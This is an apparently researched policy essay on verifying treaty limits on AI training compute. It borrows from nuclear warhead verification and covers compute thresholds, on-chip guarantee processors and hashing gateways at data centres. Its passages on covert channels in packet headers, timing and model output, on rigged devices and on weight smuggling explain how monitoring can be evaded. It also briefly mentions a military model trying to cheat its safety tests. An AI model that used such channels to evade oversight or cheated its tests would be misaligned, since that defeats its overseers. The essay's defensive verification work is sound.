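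Smaller mistakes leak information more slowly. If the beam delivered only 90 percent of the agreed neutrons, the detector would finish near 4,680. The inspector's own monitor would record the shortfall, so the inspector could work out that the warhead's share was 3,200, give or take 700. A beam that was always 1 percent weak would leave the count 32 short, which is too small to notice in one reading but clear in the average of a hundred. A slightly misplaced container would produce bright and dark edges along the outlines of the warhead's parts.

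These details matter even between countries that both know how to build warheads, partly because an enemy who knew a warhead's exact composition might estimate how many neutrons would disable it (Wellerstein, 2016, *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*).

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The statistical test works without their original positions, so the inspector would see that something was wrong without seeing where. The host could also look at the results first, but it could then withhold any that exposed its cheating. The risk of a leak also deters the host from cheating, which John Finney of University College London, quoted in Physics World, called a "nice twist".

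Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake, but testing one on detectors preloaded for a real warhead would reveal part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues thought each measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, which would rule out the many repeats that cryptographers use to make cheating almost impossible.

All of these methods also still need a trusted reference item. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) notes that the items the host declares could all match one another and all be equivalent to an empty container. The Princeton method makes this somewhat harder because the reference warhead itself has to be available at each inspection, whereas a template system only has to store a record of it.

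### Physics and an unpredictable choice

The bubble detectors are simple compared with the complicated equipment in a conventional barrier, but they give the inspector a whole set of numbers rather than a very simple output. The inspector's confidence in those numbers comes partly from physics that both sides can check for themselves. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) extends this approach with a passive sensor designed to produce trustworthy data without trusted electronics or conventional cryptography.

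The rest of the confidence comes from the inspector's choice. Marleau and colleagues considered this one of the most valuable parts of the proposal and noted that it would work with any detector sensitive enough to tell the objects apart. But the choice convinces only the inspector who makes it. Another government would have to trust that the host and the inspector had not agreed on the choices beforehand, which is awkward for a treaty meant to reassure the rest of the world.

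The same two sources of trust are available in computing. Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm the result of any computation, but they take a great deal of extra computing. It would take less computing for a host that had trained a model in secret to give the inspector a hash commitment to its records, and for the inspector to then check randomly chosen pieces. A physical device could also help, such as an optical splitter, which diverts a fixed share of the light in a data-centre cable without running any software. But random checks cover only what the host has declared. An inspector who checks every declared warhead learns nothing about one hidden in another bunker, and the same would be true of an undeclared training run.

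## Turning a compute limit into a question a device can answer

Governments have so far written compute limits for companies that report their own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check those figures. A company and a regulator can discuss disagreements about what to count, but a host and an inspector would have to settle them all before sealing a device, because afterwards they would see only its pass-or-fail light.

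### Attribute or template?

An attribute test for a training run would check whether the total number of operations was below a public limit, *L*. The barrier would hide the total itself, just as a barrier in warhead verification hides the mass of a plutonium core. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of this kind ("fewer than X operations") as an example of something inspectors might verify, and adds that whether the rule makes anyone safer is a separate question.

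A template test would compare the run's traces, such as its power use over time, with those of a reference run that both sides know was small. Templates suit training runs much less well than warheads. Warheads of one type share a design, so a genuine one should resemble the template. A test for a treaty on size has to pass every small run, whatever the model. A small run on satellite images might fail against a template from a small run on text, although both are legal. A pass would also reveal that the two runs were alike, which the inspector doesn't need to know.

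The size of a run is also hard to judge from a template. Training repeats almost the same step many times, so an hour of a large run can look like an hour of a small one. To tell them apart, the device would have to compare how long the runs lasted and how many chips they used, which amounts to counting operations. Ansari describes classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but they did not measure the total size of a run. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

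The trusted reference is a further problem. Inspectors can pick a genuine warhead from a deployed missile, but they have no comparable source for a training run that is certain to be small. The two sides would have to make one by running an agreed program on public data, in a building both could inspect, and counting the operations as it ran. The inspector would trust the template only because of that count, so the template would depend on an attribute measurement. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that temporary access to the host's code would supply correctly labelled examples, but a host with a classified run would probably refuse.

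Templates could still do the smaller job of counting training steps. If both sides knew how many operations one step took, the device could check that later steps matched that step and count them. At a hypothetical 10²⁰ operations a step, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a million steps.

### Limits in law and in draft

The choice of *L* determines how many chips a host can own before anyone needs to ask how they are being used. The EU's limit is 10²⁵ operations, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain how companies should count them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its limit at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of that law's requirements apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment,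 2025), a test that would be meaningless for an army.

Current proposals would move these numbers in both directions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the EU limit to 10²⁶ because the present one would capture too many older models. Anthropic has drafted a US federal bill that would set the threshold at 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

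David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ he associates with leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that the figure includes training done after the main run, and one commenter replied that the company's largest models may still have used more. A device with a limit of 10²⁶ would therefore pass most of that year's Claude models.

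### What counts as one run

A host could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, call the model finished, and start a "new" run from the saved copy. Real runs also crash and restart from saved copies, so an inspector could not treat every restart as suspicious. The definition of a run therefore has to be based on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A run would include every operation that went into the final weights or any earlier copy they came from.

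California's law does roughly this, because it adds later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) to the original total. The EU is more lenient. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A treaty rule like that would be easy to abuse if it applied to each change separately, since three changes of just under a third would almost double the total. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate limit of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

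A separate limit would help with the Pentagon's plan to continue training copies of commercial models on classified data, since a device at the classified site would measure only the last stage. Suppose the company had already used 8 × 10²⁵ operations. A limit of 2 × 10²⁵ on the classified stage would keep the total under 10²⁶, but anyone could subtract it from 10²⁶ and learn the company's figure. The parties could avoid this by fixing the same limits for every model, say 7 × 10²⁵ for the company's stage and 3 × 10²⁵ for the classified one. They would then have to reject a few combinations that stay under 10²⁶, such as 8 × 10²⁵ followed by 10²⁵.

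Some computing contributes to a model without directly changing its weights. For example, developers use existing models to write synthetic training data for new ones, and they use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a parent model's outputs. The Commission and Erben and colleagues disagree about some of this.

| Computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
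| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data are not public, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if the data could also train other models |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, though running the parent may |
| Building a model from several trained models | Counts all of them | Depends on the method, and sometimes only the largest counts |

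The rule chosen for the last row can change a total tenfold. If a developer builds one model from ten others that took 10²⁵ operations each, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10²⁶, while the rule Erben and colleagues suggest for such cases gives 10²⁵. They acknowledge that a developer could use their rule to hide operations.

Leaving out data generation could hide even more compute. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to produce each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, so a rule that counted only training would have captured about 0.2 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because its value depended on the state of the model at the time.

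Exemptions that depend on purpose are a bigger problem for a treaty than for a regulator. A regulator can ask a company why it abandoned an experiment, but a sealed device could not distinguish a failed experiment from a successful run that the host had labelled a failure. The exemption for parent models is safe only if the limit also applies to every parent, including those the host never uses for anything else. A treaty would do better to count nearly all compute and set a higher limit to compensate.

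The definition also has to cover a run split across several sites. Two data centres with 10,000 accelerators each might each stay below 10²⁶ but together exceed it. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to evade an agreement could spread a run across many small facilities, so inspectors might have to monitor even sites with around 5,000 chips. Either one device adds up the totals from all the sites, or each site gets a share of the limit.

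The counting period matters for a similar reason. With a fresh limit of 10²⁶ operations every quarter, a host could use 7 × 10²⁵ in March and another 7 × 10²⁵ in April on the same model. Erben and colleagues estimate that most current leading runs last two to four months, and they consider runs of more than a year unlikely. A running total over the previous twelve months would therefore cover most runs in full.

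### What a chip count can prove

The Commission's guidelines estimate a run's compute by multiplying the number of accelerators, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the percentage of that speed they achieved. An inspector who knows only the first three can set the percentage to 100 and calculate a ceiling. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has a peak speed of close to 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. In 90 days, 10,000 of them could perform at most

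10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵

operations. If inspectors could confirm that the host had no more accelerators than that, they could certify that no run within those 90 days reached 10²⁶ without seeing any of the work. The ceiling covers undeclared runs on those chips as well as declared ones. It doesn't cover chips hidden elsewhere, or work the host did before the period began.

The maximum compute a host could have used also rises every day. The same 10,000 accelerators could pass 10²⁶ operations after 116 days. Over a full year, a chip count alone would be enough to show that a host stayed under that limit only if it had about 3,170 accelerators or fewer.

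With 50,000 accelerators, a developer could perform at most 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The number of chips is no longer enough to show that the run stayed under the limit, so a device would have to show that it used less than about 26 percent of capacity. The calculation also depends on the number format, because chips can work faster on less precise numbers. Erben and colleagues report that halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed.

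| Accelerators | Format | Ceiling over 90 days | Share of capacity that reaches 10²⁶ | Share that reaches 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16-bit | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | Out of reach | 13% |
| 10,000 | 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 64% | 6.4% |
| 50,000 | 16-bit | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 8-bit | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 13% | 1.3% |

Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore defeats the simple certificate for 10,000 accelerators and halves the share that 50,000 could devote to the run. Unless the device can confirm a host's claim that it trained in 16-bit, the inspector has to assume the host used the fastest format that would work for training.

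The parties could instead count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, which would make the ceilings equal again. The Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the precision, and this seems the better rule. Erben and colleagues note that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If the same holds for 8-bit training, counting 8-bit operations as half would let a host do almost twice as much useful training under the same limit. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with very simple one-bit operations, so the treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation.

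No real run reaches the ceiling, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 percent of peak speed. At 60 percent, even the 10,000 accelerators working in 8-bit would perform only 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. An inspector could not rely on that figure, because 60 percent is what companies usually achieve and not a physical maximum. A state that wanted to cheat would have reason to do better, and 65 percent would be enough to exceed the limit. Baker and colleagues list finding the best achievable utilisation for a given job as an unsolved research problem.

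A host that runs at low utilisation has the opposite problem. A legal run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations on 50,000 accelerators at 40 percent utilisation would occupy all the chips for 52 of the 90 days, or 58 percent of the available time. A device that measured only chip time and had to assume peak speed would have a limit of 26 percent, so it would fail this run. To pass, the host would have to keep the run below about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The alternative is a device that measures operations directly, with counters on the chips or instruments outside them.

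Scher and Thiergart describe a method based on chip time, called compute accounting. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks the entries, and the unaccounted time has to be too short for a violation. In 90 days, 50,000 accelerators provide 108 million chip-hours, and 10²⁶ operations would take 27.8 million of them at peak speed. The host would therefore have to show that at least 80.2 million chip-hours went to other work. Generating synthetic data and answering users' questions both consist of running a finished model, so the inspector would need a way to tell them apart.

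Measurement error reduces the permitted total further. The Commission allows companies' estimates to be wrong by 30 percent. A device with that margin of error would have to fail any run it measured at about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations or more to be sure of catching one of 10²⁶. As a cross-check, it could also estimate the total from the model, which for many language models is about six operations per weight for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The numbers of weights and tokens would both be secret in a military run, so the calculation would have to take place inside the barrier.

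### How much a yes or no gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the inspector can partly predict it. An inspector who is already 99 percent sure of a pass learns about 0.08 bits on average.

Several questions are much more revealing, as they would be with a plutonium core's mass. Suppose the inspector knows that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations and can choose a new limit after each answer. The best first limit is 10²⁵, because either answer leaves a tenfold range. The next answer leaves a range of about 3.2 times, and each one after that reduces the ratio between the top and bottom of the range to its square root. After *n* answers the ratio is

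100^(1/2ⁿ)

Five answers would place the total within a range of about 15 percent, and ten within about half a percent.

The limit therefore has to be fixed before the run starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators review the threshold twice a year, which is sensible for new models. But if each new limit also applied to old runs, five years of reviews would produce ten answers about the same total, though these would narrow it down less efficiently than limits chosen to halve the remaining possibilities each time.

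Changing the period has the same effect as changing the limit. An inspector who could ask about the first 30 days, then the first 45, would learn how fast the total was growing. Separate answers for each site would show how the host had divided the work. Asking the same question repeatedly can also show how close the total is to the limit, as it can with a borderline plutonium source. The device should therefore measure once and keep showing the same answer.

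The device's other outputs need the same care. Adding an "error" light gives a test three possible results, which can disclose up to 1.6 bits. The date of the test could disclose more. If the host requested a test whenever it finished a training run, the inspector would learn when the run ended. Learning which of twelve equally likely months that was gives the inspector 3.6 bits of information. Tests should therefore take place on fixed dates, whether or not the host has trained anything.

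Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much more open scheme for companies. Each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours and publish the share that went to each kind of work, such as research or serving customers. A share rounded to the nearest percent can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. Publishing shares may suit a company that wants to reassure the public, but a classified site would be disclosing how it divides its effort. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error for 50,000 accelerators over 90 days would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice a limit of 10²⁵.

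### What the chip count discloses

The simplest certificate, a verified count of chips, reveals more than the light does, because an inspector who knows the number and type of a site's accelerators also knows its full capacity.

A host could disclose less by replacing the count with a yes-or-no attribute. For a 90-day period, the question might be whether the site has fewer than 6,400 accelerators, a threshold that also covers 8-bit training. A site with 500 would get the same answer as one with 6,000. But inspectors walking through the building could probably estimate the number fairly well from the racks and cooling equipment, so someone else might have to do the counting, or the host would have to cover much of the room.

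Larger sites are harder to check without revealing how many chips they have. If the treaty told the inspector that the run must take less than 26 percent of capacity, the inspector could divide the limit on operations by 0.26, get a capacity of about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and work out that the site has 50,000 accelerators. The public limit should therefore be in operations, with the percentage calculated inside the device. The host would still have to enter the number of chips, and could enter too few to raise the permitted share. One compromise is for inspectors to confirm only that the site has no more than, say, 60,000 accelerators. The device would have to assume the full 60,000, which would cut the permitted share from 26 to 21 percent for 16-bit arithmetic.

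Some of this information is already public in rough form. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule limits capacity rather than operations, and 760 H100s could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in a year. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that such rented access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute. The same analysts had put it at more than a third in April. Because the estimates changed so much in seven months, a rival could still learn a lot from an official count, especially of a secret military site.

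### Planning for a red light

A red light could mean that the host broke the limit, that the device was faulty, or that the host failed to account for enough chip time. The last is quite likely for a large site, where the host must explain at least three-quarters of the chips' work to pass. The parties should agree beforehand that red means "not shown to be below the limit" and on what will happen after a red light.

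After a first red light, the parties could repeat the test once, using a second copy of the device on the same stored records. This would catch a broken device but give the inspector one more answer. After a second red light, the host could either make a further disclosure agreed in advance, such as a fuller register of its other work, or be treated as in breach. If the parties waited for a red light before agreeing on these steps, the inspector would ask for the complete records, and the host would refuse and blame the device.

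A host also knows its own total, so it can usually predict the result. If it could decline a test without consequences, it would take only the tests it expected to pass. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make the refusal a breach. If test dates were fixed, a missed test would count as a red light.

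## Sealed devices on the chips and at the data-centre gate

Verifying a limit on training compute requires an instrument that can count operations, or at least show that the host's chips had no time to exceed the limit. Researchers have proposed putting a small processor beside every accelerator to monitor its work, or a device where the data centre's cables leave the building to record everything that goes in or out. Both would keep the host's data behind a barrier and give the inspector a much smaller output. Nobody has built a complete version of either.

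### A processor beside every accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts each accelerator in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small extra chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the accelerator pass through this processor, which keeps a record of the work. The design would be public, so experts from any country could study it.

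The guarantee processor does the same job as the computers in the shielded cabinet at Los Alamos, but it examines an accelerator's traffic instead of a warhead's radiation and produces a signed statement instead of coloured lights. Each guarantee processor signs with its own private key, and a separate circuit wipes the key if somebody opens the enclosure. That circuit could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses.

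A compute certificate probably doesn't need fuses that disable the chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an enclosure used for verification only has to show signs of tampering, so that a host could not secretly open many of them. The chips need to disable themselves only if they must enforce a promise about future use, because a state willing to cheat openly could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chips. A certificate covers work already done, so the host would not have to accept a device that could destroy the host's chips.

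### Adding up the operations

Thousands of accelerators share a large training run, so each guarantee processor can count only part of it. Whenever its accelerator produces an intermediate result, the processor attaches a signed receipt recording how many operations went into it. The next device checks the receipt and adds its own operations to the count. If three devices contribute *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a model, the final receipt can show a total of *X* + *Y* + *Z*. The devices can then replace it with a receipt showing only that the total is less than *L*, and the inspector receives only this second receipt.

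Adding up the accelerators' receipts can count the same operations more than once. Suppose two accelerators each perform 10 operations and swap results, so that each now holds a result based on 20. Each performs 10 more, and they swap again. Adding their two receipts of 30 gives 60, although they have performed only 40 operations in total. Accelerators swap results constantly during training, so this double counting would soon make legal runs appear to exceed the limit. The devices therefore have to track where each contribution came from.

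A host could also use outside compute, for example by loading the results of an earlier computation and labelling them as training data. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem, though they think researchers can probably solve it.

A count for one model does not cover other models trained on the same chips. To account for those, the host would have to combine receipts for all its work until they added up to the data centre's full capacity, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. The guarantee processors would make this easier because they could confirm that a chip had been idle, which the host could otherwise only assert.

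Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that a host would have to compromise many devices to break a rule about training, but perhaps only one to smuggle out a powerful model. The count of training computation may be more fragile than this suggests, because a single rigged device could take in a half-trained model, attach a false receipt for a new, untrained one, and pass it back to honest devices, which would start counting from zero. Full accounting would help, because the honest devices would still have receipts for the earlier work, which the host would have to explain.

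### Statements from a military site

Aarne and Petrie suggest putting FlexHEG devices in particular government or military data centres. Such a site could have no outside network connection, and only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance" would leave its classified side. They also imagine a military using the devices to prove that one of its models had tried to cheat its safety tests. Without proof, a rival might think the claim was a trick to make it slow down.

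They extend the idea to other sensitive places. A biological laboratory could show that it used its accelerators for ordinary data analysis rather than to train AI models, if other measures stopped it from processing the data elsewhere. A drone might carry a device confirming that its software requires a human decision, but Aarne and Petrie call this speculative, partly because the owner could swap the chip when a war began. A compute limit is one of the easier things to check, because it is a number. Petrie and colleagues doubt that a chip could tell whether someone intends to use a result maliciously.

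FlexHEG's flexibility would worry a military host. The parties can update the rules the processor checks, whereas the Los Alamos system held its limits in read-only memory. Testing an old run against a series of new limits could narrow down its total, so the host would want a veto over updates. Petrie and colleagues considered permanent restrictions on future updates but concluded that early versions probably could not have them. They suggest that the best way to protect users' privacy may be to use the devices only for verification, with no way to force an update.

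A signed statement also contains more data than an indicator light, which leaves more room to leak secrets. Many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, and a rigged processor could choose that number to leak a few secret bits. The parties could avoid this with a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

### Three routes to a shared design

The parties could start from an existing design. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source projects for security chips, which they prefer to commercial products developed in a hurry and designed to resist weaker attackers. But a hidden weakness can survive public inspection. For example, people have long suspected that the National Security Agency weakened two US encryption standards.

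The two sides could instead design everything together, as Britain and Norway did. Each would have to justify every choice to the other, which would make it much harder to secretly add a flaw.

If the blocs did not trust each other enough for that, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would release a statement only if both processors produced it, which would block any extra message from a single rigged processor. The parties would still need to protect the circuit that compares the two outputs, perhaps by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be strong. They advise against having each bloc build its rival's processors,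 because it could hide a flaw that let it restrict the rival's computing.

They expect the parties to mix these routes. Experts can check a processor's logic mathematically, so an existing design might be good enough. The science of physical seals is less developed, so the parties would probably need to work on those together.

A state could still tamper with a well-designed device during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose permanent observers from each bloc, random assignment of chips to test laboratories, and destructive examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 10,000, roughly the number of accelerators that could reach 10²⁶ operations in four months, discovery would be almost certain, provided that the examiners could recognise a rigged device.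 A state that needed only a handful would probably escape detection.

The devices will take years to reach data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain in use for the most advanced training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

Adding parts to existing servers would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which would put the guarantee processor in the path of the data, so that nobody had to trust the accelerator's records of its work. But an added part is easier to disconnect, and the inspector would have to know that nobody had swapped it.

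They wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable. In April 2026 Ansari judged that on-chip counting of operations still needed research, and found that nobody had published how much a chip slows down when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but its designers intended them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Hardware AI Governance Lab expects to release its first design profile in late 2026, with working demonstrations to follow.

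### Why one trusted chip is so hard to get

Some accelerators already offer part of this protection through confidential computing, which runs a job in a secure enclave that the machine's operator cannot look into and issues a signed hash of the software inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that used an enclave on an H100 to test a Google model with secret questions, without showing Google the questions or the testers the model. The pilot used a single accelerator, and the team named clusters of many machines as the next milestone. A training run near 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of accelerators. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2025 that these features did not yet support jobs spread over several accelerators, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. The protection also assumes that the operator and the chip's manufacturer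 will not conspire, and in the pilot Google's own services signed and checked the report on the software. In a classified run the host operates the machines and may have power over the manufacturer, so an inspector would have to assume that they could conspire. If the manufacturer came from the inspector's country, the host would have the same concern about the manufacturer and the inspector.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. A capable state could hide a malicious function in a circuit block that the designer buys from a supplier. It could alter the trace impurities that make a transistor work without changing the visible layout. Or it could substitute one piece of silicon for another when the manufacturer assembles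 the package. Software updates cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use.

The last kind of attack is becoming more relevant as manufacturers build processors from several pieces of silicon. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) warn that such designs give attackers many more openings, although they also let designers physically isolate the most trusted circuits from the rest. These chips are also far more complex than the Apple IIe's 6502 processor. Ansari describes a simple licence-checking circuit that would need up to 40,000 transistors, about nine times as many as the 6502, and the H100 around it has 80 billion.

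Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral authorities and strictest for the chips where sabotage would do most harm. Relying on neutral authorities would be difficult in a treaty between rivals. Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG because they thought it extremely hard to find a third party that every major power would trust.

### Hashing everything at the gate

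*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device that does not need a chip both sides trust. The device sits between the data centre's computers and the outside world and hashes everything that crosses. The inspector receives only the hashes, which commit the host to its data, just as the punched card commits it to a warhead template. If the host can show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic, it cannot have sent the results of secret work out through the monitored cables.

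The device first has to remove ways of hiding messages in the traffic. Each data packet has a header with technical fields that the sender can fill in freely. A sender who chose port number 5000 or 5001 for each connection would pass on one bit each time, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device overwrites these fields. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too.

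The replacement values have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. If either side chose them alone, it could encode a message in them, so the host and the inspector generate them together. Each picks a random number and hands over a commitment to it. Once both have done so, they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the host picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. They would generate the values in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order.

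The inspector's own processor can then calculate the hashes, even though it handles the host's traffic, because the host can check everything the processor sends. A passive optical splitter on the fibre to the inspector sends some of the light to the host. The splitter is made of glass and has no electronics to rig. The host already has the data, so it can calculate each hash itself and compare the results. Each hash has only one correct value, so the processor cannot hide a message in it without the host noticing.

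The inspector's processor could still signal by sending hashes slightly early or late, so the hashes pass through a timing device that the host controls. A second splitter after the timing device lets the inspector's equipment confirm that the host has not altered the hashes. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep either side from interfering with the other's line.

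This arrangement eases the dispute over who opens the equipment last. The host can keep or destroy the inspector's processor afterwards, because it produced only a list of hashes that both sides have checked. The inspector still needs to know that nobody replaced the processor while it was running.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest building the device from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. They argue, much as Kütt and Glaser do for the Apple IIe, that a saboteur at the factory could not easily foresee which circuits the buyer would later put where. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas one typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second.

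### Challenging the records

The hashes become useful when the inspector picks some and asks for the data behind them. The host sends the data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector challenges *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

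With 3,200 challenges, an inspector would have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. The total number of records makes no difference, so 3,200 would be enough for a small site or a very large one.

A violation of a compute limit would usually be far bigger than 0.1 percent. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 26 percent of what 50,000 accelerators could do in 90 days. If the host covered the run with false records, and each record stood for the same amount of work, eleven challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one. But the host would do better to create no records, because results that never cross the gate leave no hash to challenge.

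A short message is easy to guess from its hash. If each hash covered one token of an AI model's text, from a vocabulary of 200,000, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 hashes and read the text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip working for a month could recover about seven tokens of ordinary prose from a single hash. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, or many packets at once. Hashing longer stretches also takes less storage, but re-running each challenge then takes more computation. In their worst case, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have to keep 1,260 million gigabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the site's cost.

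### What can still get out

The hardest leak to stop is in the model's own output. Small differences in arithmetic between machines mean that a re-run may not reproduce every word, so the checker has to allow some variation, and a host could hide information in it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 accelerators producing text at full speed, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures could also leak information, but only about a thousand bits a day.

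These figures assume that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables. Somebody must therefore watch for radio transmitters, signals on the power lines and people carrying drives, a task Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They also do not address undeclared data centres or whether declared work obeys the rules.

### The gateway at an isolated site

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for a commercial site that answers customers' requests all day. A classified training site might load its data once and then exchange almost nothing with the outside for months. This would make the traffic easier to verify in some ways, because the inspector could challenge every one of the few hashes and there would be little outgoing text in which to hide a message. The host could also encrypt its traffic before it reached the device, which hashes encrypted data equally well, so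 the inspector's processor would never handle readable secrets.

But the traffic would no longer reveal much about the computing. At a busy commercial site, declared and repeatable work can account for most of the chips' time, which leaves little room for a hidden run. A large isolated site would still have to account for about three-quarters of its chips' time to pass. A few files crossing the gate could not account for that much work, because a small run or a huge one could produce the same files.

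The host also might not need to transmit the model. Analysts could use it on site, or someone could carry it out on a drive. Even at the mock weapons laboratory in Norway, the inspectors could not rule out smuggling from a single room. A drive is easier to hide than plutonium, and a military data centre has many more people and deliveries than that laboratory.

The parties could draw the boundary more tightly. Cankaya and colleagues allow for taps at any level of the network between the site's edge and its computers. If the perimeter enclosed only the machine room, analysts elsewhere on the base would have to send their questions through the gateway, so using a secret model would leave hashes. The host would dislike this, because the inspector would see when the base was busy. The host could send random filler to keep the traffic constant, but the filler would need its own rules, since a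 host could hide a model in data that looks random.

The host would find challenges harder to accept than the hashes, because each challenge requires it to bring classified data into a facility that the inspector also trusts. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warn that a scheme suited to low-sensitivity data, such as road traffic patterns, may be impractical for state secrets.

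The gateway cannot rule out secret work inside the site, so Cankaya and colleagues call for separate evidence of how heavily the chips have been used. They suggest measuring the chips' output or tapping the internal network that carries data between accelerators during training. An internal tap would record the training itself, but it would have to handle far more traffic than the gateway does, and all of that traffic would be secret.

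## Power meters and sample re-runs

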